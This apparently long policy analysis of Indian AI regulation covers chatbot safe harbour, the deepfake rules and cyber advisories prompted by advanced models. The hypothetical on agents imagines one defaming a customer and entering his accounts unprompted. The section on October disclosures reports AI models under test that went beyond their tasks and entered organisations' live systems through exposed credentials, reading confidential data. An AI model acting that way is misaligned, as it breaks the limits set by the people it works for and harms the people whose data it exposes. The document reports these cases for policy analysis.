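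In *Generative AI*, a July 2026 commentary, the lawyer Mohapatra describes two lines of reasoning in the ruling that are hard to reconcile. The first is that ChatGPT produces nothing without a prompt, so the user is the "originator" (the Act's term for the person who generates or sends an electronic message) and its provider is an intermediary. The second is that language models synthesise new output instead of hosting or linking to other people's, so they behave less like passive intermediaries and more like originators. Under the Act, no one can be both originator and intermediary for the same message, because the definition of an originator excludes intermediaries.

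Even a clear statement would have carried limited weight, because the court was deciding what should happen until trial, and IndiaMART would have lost on the omission point whatever ChatGPT's status. An appeal might have produced a more considered answer, but the parties settled, and the appeal judges dismissed the case as "not pressed" on 17 November 2026 (Basak, 2026, *Indiamart Inter Mesh Limited vs Open Ai Inc. And Ors*). OpenAI and other AI companies therefore still don't know whether an Indian court would give them safe harbour for their chatbots' answers.

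### If a chatbot is not an intermediary

Without safe harbour, the AI company would face the surgeon's claim under ordinary law. She would still have to prove that the chatbot made the statement, that someone else read it and that it harmed her reputation. Criminal defamation also requires the accused to have intended harm, or to have known or had reason to believe that the statement would cause it, which is hard to show for a company whose staff never saw the answer. Her case would be stronger if the company had ignored a complaint from her. Safe harbour would have allowed the company to wait for a court order, but under ordinary law the ignored complaint could become evidence against it.

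The company would also not have the duties that the IT Rules place on intermediaries, such as appointing someone to hear complaints, warning users about unlawful content and meeting deadlines for removing it. The surgeon might have a stronger claim for damages but no complaints officer to write to, and a quick correction could help her more than compensation after several years in court.

A court might also hold that the company is an intermediary but cannot meet section 79's conditions for this answer. In theory, the surgeon would then have both a complaints officer to contact and a right to sue. But the main sanction for neglecting due diligence is the loss of safe harbour, which the company would not have for text its model wrote. The duties would therefore be weakest for the content the company controls most, though the Act's residual penalty might still apply.

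The government has more leverage over a chatbot company that also runs a platform. In January 2026 MeitY challenged X over sexualised images of women that users had generated with Grok, its built-in chatbot. The ministry called X's reply "inadequate" and asked how Grok's architecture, data inputs and filters prevented such output, according to the Supreme Court Observer. X had good reason to cooperate because it needs safe harbour for hundreds of millions of ordinary posts, while a company that offers only a chatbot has much less at stake.

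In an article on Mondaq, the law firm DSK Legal similarly distinguishes platforms that host another firm's AI tool from those that build in their own. It says a platform that only gives users access to a tool someone else developed and operates may remain an intermediary, but safe harbour is doubtful for a platform with a built-in system like Grok. This distinction fits the Act reasonably well, but it leaves open who is responsible for the outside firm's tool.

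The government could still use section 69A to order internet providers to block an entire chatbot, whatever its legal status. This would not help the surgeon, because private defamation is not a ground for blocking.

### The developer behind another firm's chatbot

Many companies that offer chatbots did not build the models behind them. Suppose a hospital chain runs the chatbot that defamed the surgeon, using a model from a developer that has never dealt with her or the patient. The chain is the obvious defendant because it chose to offer the service and put its name on it.

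Whether the developer is an intermediary under the Act depends on who runs the model, which the surgeon may not know. If the developer runs it on its own servers and the hospital sends it each question, the developer receives and stores records on the hospital's behalf. It may well be an intermediary for those questions, though the same doubt applies to the answers. If the hospital downloads the model and runs it on its own machines, the developer handles no records, so it is not an intermediary under any reading, even though the model and the false answer are identical.

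In both arrangements the Act requires little of the developer as a developer. It must report cyber incidents to CERT-In and, until May 2027, pay compensation under section 43A if it negligently fails to secure sensitive personal data that it handles. Neither duty concerns the model's output. The Act does not require the developer to tell the hospital that the model tends to invent criminal records, or to correct the fault when the hospital reports it. The hospital could write such duties into its contract, but the surgeon is not a party to that contract and would probably have to argue negligence. Copyright claims like ANI's avoid this difficulty because they concern what the developer itself copied.

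MeitY's guidelines committee proposed a graded system for dividing liability between developers and deployers (the firms that put a model into use), based on each company's function, the level of risk and whether the company had taken due care. Under such a system, the hospital might be liable for switching off a safety filter, and the developer for releasing a model with a known fault. Manish Mohta, the founder of an AI education company, told Outlook Business that liability should be "proportionate and shared among all involved parties", but that principle doesn't settle whom the surgeon could sue.

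### An agent that acts on its own

AI agents fit section 79 worse than chatbots do. Suppose a shopkeeper tells an agent to collect overdue payments and, without being told to, it emails a customer's employer and calls the customer a fraud. The agent's software has started the transmission, picked the receiver and written the message. The company that operates it would struggle to meet all three parts of the test on transmissions, while a chatbot company mainly struggles with the part on content.

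Section 11, the Act's provision on automated messages, comes closer to covering agents. Parliament was thinking of systems that follow fixed instructions, such as one that sends an invoice when stock leaves a warehouse. The shopkeeper gave the agent a goal but did not program it in the usual sense. A court could treat her instruction as programming, which would make the email hers, or decide that the company programmed the agent for its own business. The section only determines whose message it is, not who must compensate the customer.

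The Act's hacking provisions have a different gap. Section 43 makes a person who accesses a computer without permission pay compensation, and section 66 makes it a crime if the person acted dishonestly or fraudulently. If the shopkeeper's agent got into the customer's accounts system to look for money, the shopkeeper and the company may not have known, let alone acted dishonestly. The customer would have to persuade a court that one of them "accessed" the system through the agent. A claim for compensation might succeed, but a prosecution would be much harder.

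MeitY's committee wrote that agents "may require us to rethink our current approaches to governance". It recommended audit trails and human checks at critical points, which would help the customer prove what happened. The Act places no general duty on companies that run agents to provide either.

### Can the courts settle it?

The Act's wording offers a good argument for leaving the question to the courts. Parliament defined intermediaries by function, and under Prasada's answer, judges would apply that definition to each service. They can read the actual conversation to decide whether a chatbot translated something or made it up, which the drafter of a definition cannot do in advance. The ruling on ANI's claim against OpenAI showed that a High Court will apply an older statute to AI when it has to.

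A carelessly drafted statutory definition could also do damage. If any content that software has "generated or modified" fell outside safe harbour, a video platform could lose its protection by adding automatic captions. MeitY addressed a version of this problem in its February rules, which the law firm JSA (2026) says exclude routine editing, transcription and compression that do not materially change the meaning of the original. Parliament could borrow that test but not the rest of the definition, because the rules cover only audio and visual content, and a purely written answer like the one about the surgeon may fall outside them.

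The argument for legislation is that courts can decide the question only if someone brings a suitable case and sees it through. IndiaMART could afford to do that but settled. The surgeon might find a lawyer, but OpenAI or Google could settle with her too, especially if they expected to lose. A High Court's ruling is also persuasive but not binding in other states, so companies could face different rulings in Mumbai and Chennai until the Supreme Court took up the issue.

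Judges can also only decide what the existing Act means. They could hold that an AI company has no safe harbour for an invented conviction, which seems the better reading of section 79, and the surgeon could then pursue her claim. Given enough time, the courts can probably settle who is immune. But only Parliament can require companies that fall outside the definition to appoint a complaints officer, correct errors by a deadline or warn the hospital about known faults.

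To settle whether section 79 gives chatbot companies immunity, the Supreme Court would have to decide whether text that a model composes in reply to a prompt is "third party information". If it said no, the companies would be liable for such text under ordinary law. If it said yes, it would also have to decide whether composing the text counts as selecting or modifying it.

Parliament could reach the same result by amending the explanation in section 79 to exclude anything a company's own system composes, except where the system passes on someone else's material without materially changing its meaning. A separate clause would have to define developers and deployers and give each duties that do not depend on safe harbour. Without that clause, the amendment would remove the companies' protection but give the hospital's supplier no new duties. By early December, MeitY had not publicly proposed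 either change.

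## Do the synthetic content rules control deepfakes?

MeitY wrote India's synthetic content rules for pictures, video and sound, so they don't cover a chatbot's written answers. They mainly target deepfakes, the AI harm that ministers mention most often. While the rules were in draft, Vaishnaw told the Lok Sabha that deepfakes and fake news were a "serious threat", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IT Minister Vaishnaw Warns Deepfakes Threaten Democracy*.

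The synthetic content rules, an amendment to the IT Rules, took effect on 20 February 2026. They are the best test so far of whether the government can control an AI harm without a new Act. On paper, they greatly shorten the time a platform may leave a deepfake up after someone reports it. They do much less about deepfakes that nobody has reported, and there is too little public evidence to show whether fewer people now see deepfakes.

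### What the amendment requires

Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI generated content* quotes in full the definition of synthetically generated information, which has two parts. Someone must have used a computer to create or alter audio or visual material so that it appears real. The material must also portray a person or event in a way that people are likely to find "indistinguishable from a natural person or real-world event". A cloned voice meets both parts, but a cartoon of a minister does not.

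MeitY then excluded a range of ordinary uses. Its FAQ, *IT Act & Rules*, lists cropping, compression, brightness correction, blurring of faces, subtitles, translation and training materials that use made-up examples. SpicyIP's *Regulating Artificially Generated Media* (2026) explains that the ministry added the exclusions because its earlier, broader definition might have caught routine digital work.

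Companies whose tools create synthetic content, if they are intermediaries, must use reasonable technical measures to block five kinds of it:

- sexual abuse material involving children, intimate images shared without consent, and other obscene content
- deceptive impersonation of a real person
- false documents, such as identity cards and certificates
- material that helps someone make explosives or weapons
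- false recordings of events, such as a riot that never happened.

The third item fits the definition badly because a forged degree certificate shows neither a person nor an event. A company could argue that such a certificate is not synthetically generated information.

Tools may produce other synthetic content, but they must label it prominently. JSA (2026) adds that audio must open with a spoken disclosure, and that the file must carry permanent metadata with an identifier for the system that made it, "to the extent technically feasible". The company may not offer users a way to remove the label, disclosure or metadata, such as a button that exports a video without its label.

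Before publishing a post, social media platforms with more than five million registered users in India must also ask the user whether it is synthetic, use technical means to check the answer, and label the post if either the user or the check indicates that it is.

The amendment also cut the time limits for removing content and dealing with complaints, as MeitY's answers set out:

| What the platform receives | Old limit | Limit since 20 February 2026 |
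|---|---|---|
| A court order, or a reasoned notice from an authorised officer | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content, impersonation or morphed images | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other complaints asking for removal | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| Any other complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit applies to all unlawful content, so it covers an ordinary photograph or a written post as well as a deepfake.

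A platform that breaks these rules risks losing its safe harbour. A large platform automatically fails its due diligence if it "knowingly permitted, promoted, or failed to act upon" synthetic content that breaks the rules. Court Book's *Indias New IT Rules 2025* (2025) reproduces this wording from the October 2025 draft, and MeitY kept it in substance. It is unclear whether "knowingly" applies to all three verbs. If it does not, a platform could fail its due diligence because its software missed a deepfake, though the duty to check uploads requires only reasonable measures.

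Platforms must also act against users who share unlawful synthetic content, according to Vikaspedia's *The Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules*, an entry on a government-backed information portal. They may suspend an account while preserving the evidence and, where the law requires it, give the user's identity to the complainant or the authorities.

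MeitY published the amendment on 10 February and gave companies only ten days to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content*. On 26 February, six days after the rules took effect, MeitY's *Corrigenda* (2026) corrected two passages that had cited the code of criminal procedure instead of the criminal code.

### What changed from the October 2025 draft

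The draft rules required a label to cover at least 10% of the picture, or the first 10% of an audio clip, according to Outlook Business' *Govt tightens grip on deepfakes drafts rules for AI transparency*. A ten-minute podcast in a synthetic voice would have opened with a minute of disclosure. The final rules require only that the label be prominent.

A second complaint came from WITNESS (2025), a human rights group that works with video. It told MeitY that independent journalists and artists use AI to edit, caption and translate their work. Under the draft, they might have had to put a large label on honest footage, or an overcautious platform might have removed it. MeitY's narrower definition deals with most of this objection by excluding editing, subtitles and translation.

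Both changes made the rules more reasonable, but the first also made them harder to enforce. A platform and the ministry are more likely to disagree about whether a label is prominent than about whether it covers a tenth of the screen, which anyone can measure.

### One deepfake, hour by hour

Suppose a fraudster wants a video in which a newsreader appears to recommend a fake share-trading app. He first tries a commercial video generator. If its safeguards work, it blocks the request, because deceptive impersonation is one of the five banned kinds of content. He then downloads an open model, which anyone can run, and makes the video on his own computer. No intermediary handles the file at this stage, so nobody has a duty to block or label it.

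He could also have started from a labelled video. Cropping the picture removes a label in the corner, and recording the screen makes a new file without the old one's metadata. The rules bar companies from offering a tool for removing labels, but he could do either of these without one.

At 9 am he uploads the video to a large platform and declares that it is not synthetic. The platform has to check his declaration, but the file has no metadata identifying the video as synthetic, so the check depends on software that looks for signs of manipulation.

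Such software has to be extremely accurate to be useful at this scale. Suppose a platform receives ten million uploads a day from India and one in a thousand is a deceptive deepfake. A detector that catches 90% of the deepfakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine posts would find 9,000 deepfakes and miss 1,000. It would also flag almost 100,000 genuine posts, about eleven for every deepfake it found. These figures are illustrative, but the problem remains as long as genuine posts greatly outnumber fakes. The platform can set the detector to flag fewer posts, but it will then miss more deepfakes.

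A false alarm at this stage usually results in a wrong label, which is milder than removal but can still do harm. If a bystander films a policeman beating a man and the platform labels the video as synthetic, the policeman can cite the label in his defence.

The newsreader's video gets through the check and starts to spread. The removal deadlines start only when a platform receives a complaint or an order, so none applies between 9 am and 1 pm. A viewer who pays the fraudster at 10 am loses her money before the platform has any deadline to remove the video.

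At 1 pm a colleague sends the newsreader the video, and she complains to the platform. Impersonation is in the two-hour category, so the platform has until 3 pm to remove it. Under the old limit it would have had until 1 pm the next day. The amendment has cut the longest time the video can lawfully stay up from 28 hours after upload to six, a large improvement for someone who finds the video quickly. If she had found it only after three days, the total would have fallen from 96 hours to 74, and most people who were going to see it would have done so already.

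By then, other people have posted copies on two more platforms. She can complain to each platform or go to the police. If a suitably senior officer sends one of the platforms a reasoned notice at 6 pm, that platform has until 9 pm to remove the copy. Officials can send such notices through the Sahyog portal, as Hindustan Times' *The government's two routes to getting social media posts taken down, explained* (2026) describes. But each notice covers only the posts it identifies, so the fraudster can upload the video again at 10 pm unless the platforms also look for matching copies.

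The video also reaches family groups on an encrypted messaging app. The app's company cannot read messages in transit, so it cannot scan them for deepfakes on its servers. The duty to check user declarations also fits poorly because it covers content that users "display, upload or publish", and sending a private message is not really publishing. The company can act against the sender's account if a recipient reports the message, but most people who would report it already recognise the video as fake.

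The rules therefore work best once the victim has found the video on a large public platform and complained. They also put useful pressure on the makers of commercial tools, which many casual offenders use because running a model at home takes some skill and a good computer. If two popular apps block the request, a schoolboy who wants to humiliate a classmate may give up, but a gang that makes its living from fraud probably will not.

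### What has happened since February

There appears to be no published count of the deepfakes that platforms have labelled or removed under the amendment. The largest relevant figure comes from Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. Surya and Usmani report in *Blocked, never told why* that Meta restricted 5.44 million pieces of content in India from January to June 2026, up from 28,000 in the same months of 2025. The 2026 figure averages about 30,000 a day, which is more than the total for the first half of 2025.

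This number is very weak evidence about deepfakes. It combines synthetic content with other material, and the period it covers began seven weeks before the rules took effect. A surge in takedown notices, a cautious legal department or a change in how Meta counts could each explain part of the increase. The figure shows a major change in how Meta handles Indian content, and both supporters and critics of the rules could cite it.

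The evidence on labels comes from officials, who said in April that platforms' compliance with the requirement for prominent labels was unsatisfactory, according to DT Next's *Always-on, unmissable labels*. They gave no figures in that report and were arguing for a stricter rule at the time. But they had little reason to exaggerate the failure of a requirement their own ministry had introduced two months earlier.

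On 6 August Jitin Prasada, the junior minister, told the Lok Sabha about the new deadlines and labels. The government has also introduced detection tools called Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, according to the IANS report *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026). These steps show effort, but to judge their results, Parliament would need to know how often the tools are wrong and how long deepfakes now stay online.

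That same month, The Week reports, Parliament's IT committee, chaired by Nishikant Dubey of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party, welcomed MeitY's draft changes on deepfakes and urged the government to bring them before Parliament as soon as possible. The Week describes these changes as a definition of synthetically generated information, compulsory labels, metadata and checks by large platforms. All of these had been in force since February, so the committee may not have been asking for further amendments.

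The committee was following up on a report on fake news that the Lok Sabha Secretariat (2025) had published the previous October, so it was probably relying on an old reply from the ministry. It had made the same kind of mistake in its March report. The committee may have wanted Parliament to put the rules into an Act, but little in the report suggests this. Its August request is therefore weak evidence that MPs had examined the February amendment and found it inadequate.

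Like the committee, The Pioneer missed that the rules were already in force. On 7 August, almost six months after they took effect, *MeitY unveils tougher rules for AI content* (Singh, 2026) described what platforms would have to do "if these changes take effect". If MPs and a national newspaper had not noticed the rules were in force, many victims probably did not know that they could demand removal within two hours.

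The committee's earlier report had also suggested that the government consider licensing people who make AI content. This would be a poor way to stop deepfakes, because only honest creators would apply for licences.

### A label for the whole video

On 21 April 2026, two months after the rules took effect, MeitY proposed a stricter standard for labels. According to ThePrint's *Govt pitches continuous on-screen label for AI-generated content, extends public feedback deadline* (2026), the proposal would replace "prominent visibility" with a "continuous and clearly visible display" of the label for the full duration of the content, so a notice in the opening seconds would no longer be enough.

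The officials' argument is sensible. Someone who starts watching a five-minute video two minutes in will miss a label shown only for the first five seconds. A continuous label also stays on the video when another user reposts a thirty-second excerpt from the middle, which is how many misleading clips spread. A reviewer can check fairly easily whether a label stays on screen, so the requirement would partly restore the checkable standard that the ministry gave up when it dropped the 10% rule.

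It would not affect the newsreader's video, which never had a label. It could even help the fraudster slightly, because once viewers are used to seeing a label throughout every legitimate AI video, they may assume that an unlabelled video is real.

The wording also leaves unclear how long the label must be shown. A ninety-minute documentary might contain a ten-second AI reconstruction of a battle. ThePrint takes the proposal to mean that the label must stay only for those ten seconds. But "the duration of the content" could also mean the whole film, and a platform afraid of losing its safe harbour might choose that reading and label nearly ninety minutes of genuine footage. MeitY could fix this by adding a few words.

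The Internet Freedom Foundation told the ministry that adding changes in the middle of a consultation made it hard for the public to respond properly, DT Next reports. MeitY gave people eight more days to comment on the new proposal and the rest of the March draft. The continuous label does not appear to have taken effect by early December.

### Short deadlines and lawful posts

Critics say platforms with two or three hours to decide will remove lawful posts along with deepfakes. In The Pioneer, Singh reports a concern that platforms will rely on automated systems that cannot reliably tell a deepfake from parody, satire or political commentary. Small platforms would find the deadlines hardest to meet, since few can pay a lawyer to be on duty overnight.

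The incentives support the critics. A platform that wrongly keeps a post may lose its safe harbour, but MeitY assures platforms in its answers that removing posts to comply with the rules, even with automated tools, does not endanger that protection. Employees with many notices to handle in little time will therefore usually find it safer to remove a post.

Officials reply that 36 hours was too long once a post had gone viral, and they are clearly right about some content. An intimate image made without a woman's consent harms her more with every hour it stays up, and a reviewer seldom needs much context to recognise it. The newsreader's video is nearly as easy to judge, because she can say she never recorded it.

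The government can also point to the requirements for an official notice, which must give reasons and come from an officer of sufficient rank (at least a Deputy Inspector General, according to MeitY). These requirements don't help the platform much in practice, because it still has three hours to decide whether the officer is right that a post is illegal. A complaint with a two-hour deadline involves no officer, so the platform relies on its own judgement.

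The government's reply is weakest on political posts. A realistic parody of a chief minister may count as synthetic content, but SpicyIP reads the rules as banning such portrayals only if they are deceptive. Whether a parody deceives people depends on its label, its audience and sometimes a joke that a moderator in another state does not know. The parliamentary committee recommended that software only flag suspicious content and that people review it, but a two- or three-hour limit leaves little time for review.

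There is some evidence that officials' notices reach well beyond deepfakes. Singh reported in August, in *‘Bid to eliminate the messenger’*, that platforms were increasingly restricting posts by journalists, political parties, activists and media organisations after officials used section 79(3)(b), which makes safe harbour conditional on removal. Surya and Usmani open their article with a Tamil film critic's satirical post about a political party. These cases do not show what share of removals are wrong, and some of the posts may have been unlawful, but they involve the kind of speech that critics expected the short deadline to affect.

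Nobody can properly count wrongful removals while users do not know why their posts were removed, and the rules do not require anyone to tell them. In October a High Court held that notifying affected users was essential to natural justice, according to Hindustan Times' *In spotlight after HC ruling* (2026). If platforms follow MeitY's December advisory on sharing takedown notices, more users will be able to challenge removals, and their challenges will provide some of the evidence needed to count the wrongful ones.

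A better rule would separate hiding a post temporarily from removing it permanently. Platforms could keep the two-hour limit for intimate images and for impersonation that the victim reports. For other content, they could hide the post within three hours, tell the user, and restore it after a few days unless a court or an independent reviewer confirmed that it was unlawful. An official could still suppress a post on the day it mattered, such as just before an election. Platforms may therefore need a court order before they hide a political post, unless the person in the video says that it is fake.

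### What data would show whether a statute would do better

MeitY could make many of these improvements by amending the rules again. A statute is worth the extra time only if the rules are failing for reasons the ministry cannot fix, and the likely reasons depend on what the data show.

The most useful figures would be the time from upload to removal and the number of views during that time. Platforms can meet every deadline in the amendment even if most viewers see a deepfake before anyone complains. If this is what happens, a statute with the same deadlines would do no better, and the money would be better spent on detection and on quicker ways for victims to report.

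It would also help if investigators recorded whether each confirmed harmful deepfake came from a commercial tool, a platform's own tool or a model that someone ran at home. If many came from companies that avoid the rules by arguing that they are not intermediaries, the case for an Act that covers those companies directly would be strong. Deepfakes from models run at home would be a weaker reason to legislate. Parliament could require developers to build safeguards into models before publishing them, but this would not affect the copies of older models already on people's computers.

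Researchers could test labelling without waiting for the platforms by uploading a few thousand harmless AI videos, some with their metadata intact and some without, and counting how many received a label. They should include genuine videos to measure false alarms. A platform that missed the videos with intact metadata would be failing to comply. If it caught those and missed the rest, the cause would be technical, and heavier penalties would mostly encourage it to label genuine posts as AI-generated.

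Platforms should also publish how many removals users challenged and how many posts the platforms then restored. A high restoration rate for posts that officials had flagged would support the critics. A low rate would be harder to interpret, because users who were never notified of a removal cannot challenge it.

The clearest advantage of a statute may be its sanctions. Losing safe harbour is an uncertain penalty and badly suited to ordinary failures. A platform that labels 70% of the AI videos it should label deserves some penalty, but hardly the loss of protection for everything its users post. An Act could let a regulator fine the platform in proportion to the failure, and could make it an offence to remove a label to deceive people. Before Parliament built such a system, MeitY would need to show that platforms were missing their deadlines or ignoring labels, and how often. It could start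 by requiring the largest platforms to publish these figures monthly.

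## Can advisories manage the risks of the most advanced models?

In April 2026, Indian regulators began to face a cybersecurity risk from advanced AI models, the most capable general-purpose systems. Some of these models had become very good at finding software flaws, which attackers can use to break in before the software's owner fixes them. Platforms cannot stop such attacks by removing content. Indian agencies responded mostly with advisories to the organisations that might be attacked.

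Claude Mythos Preview prompted most of them. Its developer, the American company Anthropic, announced the model on 7 April and described it as too dangerous for public release, according to *Three Things India Should Do in the Age of Accelerated Vulnerability Discovery*, a brief from the Takshashila Institution, a Bengaluru think tank. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers.

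The same ability can help defenders find and fix flaws in their own systems before attackers exploit them. But defenders need access to the model, and *The Making of a Mythos*, from the Delhi defence think tank MP-IDSA, warns that restricted release creates an asymmetry between those who have access and those who don't. Despite the restriction, unauthorised users reached the model through an outside vendor, according to a Reuters report of 22 April cited in *Anthropic Claude Mythos*, a bulletin from California's emergency services office (Cal OES). Anthropic said it had revoked their access.

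### What the agencies asked for

CERT-In, the national cyber response agency, issued a "high-severity" advisory dated 26 April, according to Zee Business' *CERT-In flags ‘high-severity’ AI cyber risks amid Claude Mythos concerns* (2026). Outlook Business' *AI Cyber Risks Surge* reports that the agency asked organisations to fix critical flaws within 24 hours, tighten access to their systems, watch for unusual activity and hold regular drills. It also asked small businesses to keep logs and review the risks in third-party software.

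The Reserve Bank wrote to commercial banks the next day, and to non-bank payment operators on 1 June. *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026), by the consultancy KPMG, summarises both letters. In them, the Reserve Bank told banks to plan as if an intruder were already inside their systems. The letters also covered the banks' own use of AI. A bank that gives an AI agent access to its systems should treat the agent like an employee with special privileges, by limiting what it can reach, requiring approval for some actions and logging everything it does.

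SEBI, the stock market regulator, followed on 5 May with its *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* (2026), sent to everyone from stock exchanges to investment advisers. SEBI told them to install security fixes immediately and, if eligible, to promptly join a monitoring centre set up by the two main exchanges. It also announced a task force, cyber-suraksha.ai, in which exchanges and other large market firms would agree on common defences, share intelligence about threats and review the security of their software vendors. SEBI called the document an advisory but issued it under its statutory power to regulate the market, so brokers have good reason to treat it as mandatory.

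Some of SEBI's instructions are hard to follow together. Firms must install fixes at once, but any system change, even a minor one, also needs full documentation, an impact analysis and rigorous testing. A large exchange may have the staff to do all that overnight, but a small broker will probably have to either install the fix late or install it without testing.

On 25 May CERT-In published more detailed advice for organisations in every sector. Its *Blueprint for Reducing Exposure and Defending against AI-Assisted Vulnerabilities Exploitation* (2026) suggests dealing with a flaw within 12 hours, where feasible, if attackers are already using it and it affects an organisation's most important internet-facing systems. For other serious flaws, it suggests one to five days. Its 60-day plan starts with basic protections and ends with simulated attacks. CERT-In only "encouraged" organisations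 to adopt these measures, but it also reminded them of the binding six-hour deadline for reporting cyber incidents.

In early June the Reserve Bank asked firms for board-approved gap assessments by 30 June, which it could then check. Firms also had to submit a plan with dates for closing the gaps, according to Outlook Business' *RBI Moves to Shield Banks from Emerging AI Threats*. The directive made directors answerable for the assessment, so it is harder to ignore than advice sent to the IT department.

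The Reserve Bank then published draft guidance on 24 June about the models that financial firms use themselves. Under RBI's *Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management, 2026* (2026), a bank would be accountable for the results of every model it uses, including those it bought. It would have to validate a vendor's model itself, even if the vendor supplied certificates. If the vendor would not disclose enough about an AI model, the bank should reduce the risk in other ways, such as using the model less.

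### What the advisories leave out

All these documents address organisations that might be attacked or that use AI. None of them requires the company that builds a model to test it, disclose what it can do, or tell an Indian authority when it causes harm. SEBI and the Reserve Bank regulate financial firms, so they had little scope to impose such requirements on model developers.

The Reserve Bank's draft comes closest, through banks' contracts. Under the draft, a contract for an outside model should give the bank enough technical documentation to validate the model, and give both the bank and its supervisor the right to audit. If a developer signed such a contract, the Reserve Bank could examine a foreign model without a new statute. But the developer can refuse these terms, and small banks have little bargaining power, like the small firms under SEBI's 2025 rule on AI tools.

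The contract also protects the bank only from models it buys. If the bank rejects a model as too risky, an attacker can still use that model against it.

Even so, it was sensible to start with the organisations at risk. They own the systems that need fixing, and their regulators can check whether they have fixed them. The advice also works against attackers whichever model they use. Outlook Business reports in *AI-Enabled Cyber Attacks Emerge as Most Important Near-Term Challenge* that a Reserve Bank survey found robust practices for testing critical systems, though financial institutions still needed to improve staff training.

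It is too early to say whether the advisories have reduced successful attacks. *Cyber Suraksha*, the security portal of the regulator SEBI, lists a CERT-In advisory of 5 November on the "escalation" of AI-driven attacks on banks, other financial firms and insurers. These firms had received more guidance than most, but criminals also have more reason to attack them, so the escalation does not show that the guidance failed.

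### The October disclosures

On 15 October, a notice on CERT-In's *Advisories* page described incidents that the earlier advisories had not been written to address. Several AI companies had told the agency that their own models had entered the live systems of Indian organisations during research and testing. The models had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal and confidential data. The Straits Times' *Rogue AI agents broke into Indian firms’ live systems, government says* (2026), a Reuters report, called the notice India's first official account of this kind. CERT-In named neither the companies nor the victims.

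The models got in through ordinary security lapses, using passwords and other credentials that organisations had left exposed in public code or application settings, or cloud accounts with overly broad permissions. This supports the advisories, because an organisation that had followed them closely would have been much harder to break into.

But none of the victims noticed the intrusions, and CERT-In learned of them only because the developers reviewed their own records and chose to report what they found. Nobody outside the companies can say how many other intrusions there were.

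CERT-In's account also omits how long the developers took to report. Information Age (November 2026) reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* that an OpenAI agent entered an Australian government health data portal in June and the government was not told until September. When credentials are exposed, a delay that long gives criminals time to find them too.

The same notice described criminals who had used freely available AI tools to break into Indian systems for money. Their attacks took a few hours from entry to final damage, while similar attacks used to take days. Victims who did not fully clean their systems were attacked again within days. A law on developers would do little about these cases, because the tools are public and the people misusing them would ignore it.

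### What CERT-In can order under section 70B

CERT-In has stronger powers than its advisories suggest. Section 70B(6) of the IT Act, as reproduced in LawX's *Section 70B of The Information Technology Act, 2000*, lets the agency demand information from service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies "and any other person", and give them directions. Unlike most duties in the IT Rules, this power applies to an AI company whether or not it is an intermediary. Failing to comply is an offence, according to Indian Kanoon's *Section 70B(7) in The Information Technology Act, 2000*.

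The power covers a wide range of parties, but CERT-In may use it only to carry out its cyber security functions under section 70B(4). For example, CERT-In might write to a developer whose agent entered the records system of a hospital in Nagpur during a test.

| What CERT-In demands | Function it could rely on | Likely strength |
|---|---|---|
| Logs of what the agent did in the hospital's system | Collecting and analysing information on cyber incidents | Strong |
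| Signs that would help other hospitals spot a similar intrusion | Forecasts and alerts | Strong |
| Results of hacking tests on a model not yet released | Forecasts and alerts, read broadly | Doubtful |
| A delay to the release of the next model | Emergency measures for handling incidents | Weak, unless that model is part of a current incident |
| Tests of whether the model helps people make biological weapons | None | No power |

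CERT-In has used the section to make general rules before, including the directions that created the six-hour reporting duty (CERT-In, 2022). A developer that found its agent inside the hospital's system would arguably already have to report it under those directions. Yet in October CERT-In described the developers' disclosures as voluntary, which suggests that it was not treating them as compulsory, though it may only have wanted to encourage other companies to come forward.

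The agency could remove the doubt without going through Parliament by issuing a new direction that requires developers to report any unauthorised entry by their models into an Indian system within six hours of discovering it. This would be the quickest improvement on the advisories and would be well within the agency's functions.

### Can the power reach a developer abroad?

On paper, the IT Act can sometimes reach conduct abroad. Section 75 applies the Act to offences committed outside India, by people of any nationality, if the conduct involves a computer in India. The agent's entry into the hospital's system clearly meets that condition. Refusing to hand over the logs is a separate offence. The developer could argue that its refusal in California involved no Indian computer, though a court might well find the link to the hospital close enough. India would have a much weaker argument for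 using the Act to obtain test results on an unreleased model, stored on American servers.

Enforcement is also difficult against a foreign company with no staff, bank account or property in India, because an Indian court has little to seize. In ANI's copyright case, OpenAI argued that it had no physical presence in India, according to AZB & Partners.

Companies can respond to government directions by serving India from abroad. After the 2022 directions required providers of virtual private networks to keep customer records for years, ExpressVPN, Surfshark and NordVPN removed their servers from India but continued to serve customers there.

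AI developers have more to lose, since they sell to Indian companies as well as to individuals. OpenAI and Anthropic announced Indian offices in 2025. According to Nadkarni, OpenAI reported that the number of Indian users of its coding app Codex quadrupled within two weeks of its launch in February 2026, the fastest growth anywhere. A company with that much business in India would probably answer a reasonable question from CERT-In, but it would be less likely to change its release plans.

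The government could also threaten to block a developer's services under section 69A. The developer would lose customers if it were blocked, but the block would not protect the hospital, because an agent running in another country can reach an Indian server even if nobody in India can use the developer's services.

### The IndiaAI Safety Institute

MeitY announced the IndiaAI Safety Institute in January 2025. It is a network of universities and other partners, and its work includes research on deepfake detection, bias and privacy. MeitY's guidelines committee also wanted it to test AI systems.

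The institute cannot require a developer to provide a model, because no Act establishes it or gives it powers. It can download an open model, or pay to use a public one like any other customer. It needs the developer's consent to test a restricted model such as Mythos Preview, or one still in development. Early tests would be most useful for these models, because a flaw found before release can be fixed before anyone exploits it.

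India has therefore given the legal power and the testing work to different bodies. CERT-In can demand information, but its job is cyber security, while the institute is supposed to test models but depends on voluntary cooperation. AIGEG only partly solves this problem. It includes a representative of the National Security Council Secretariat but leaves out the Reserve Bank and SEBI, Nadkarni reports, although these two regulators have done much of India's practical work on the risk. However, a deputy governor of the Reserve Bank said in June that a forum of regulators was also discussing models like Mythos, according to Nadkarni.

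### Would statutory powers help?

Parliament could give an authority three powers that the advisories do not provide: to have advanced models tested, to receive reports of serious incidents, and to order developers to disclose information about any serious risk, including risks unrelated to hacking. The October disclosures make the need for incident reports fairly clear, because the victims had not noticed the incidents and only the developers could have reported them.

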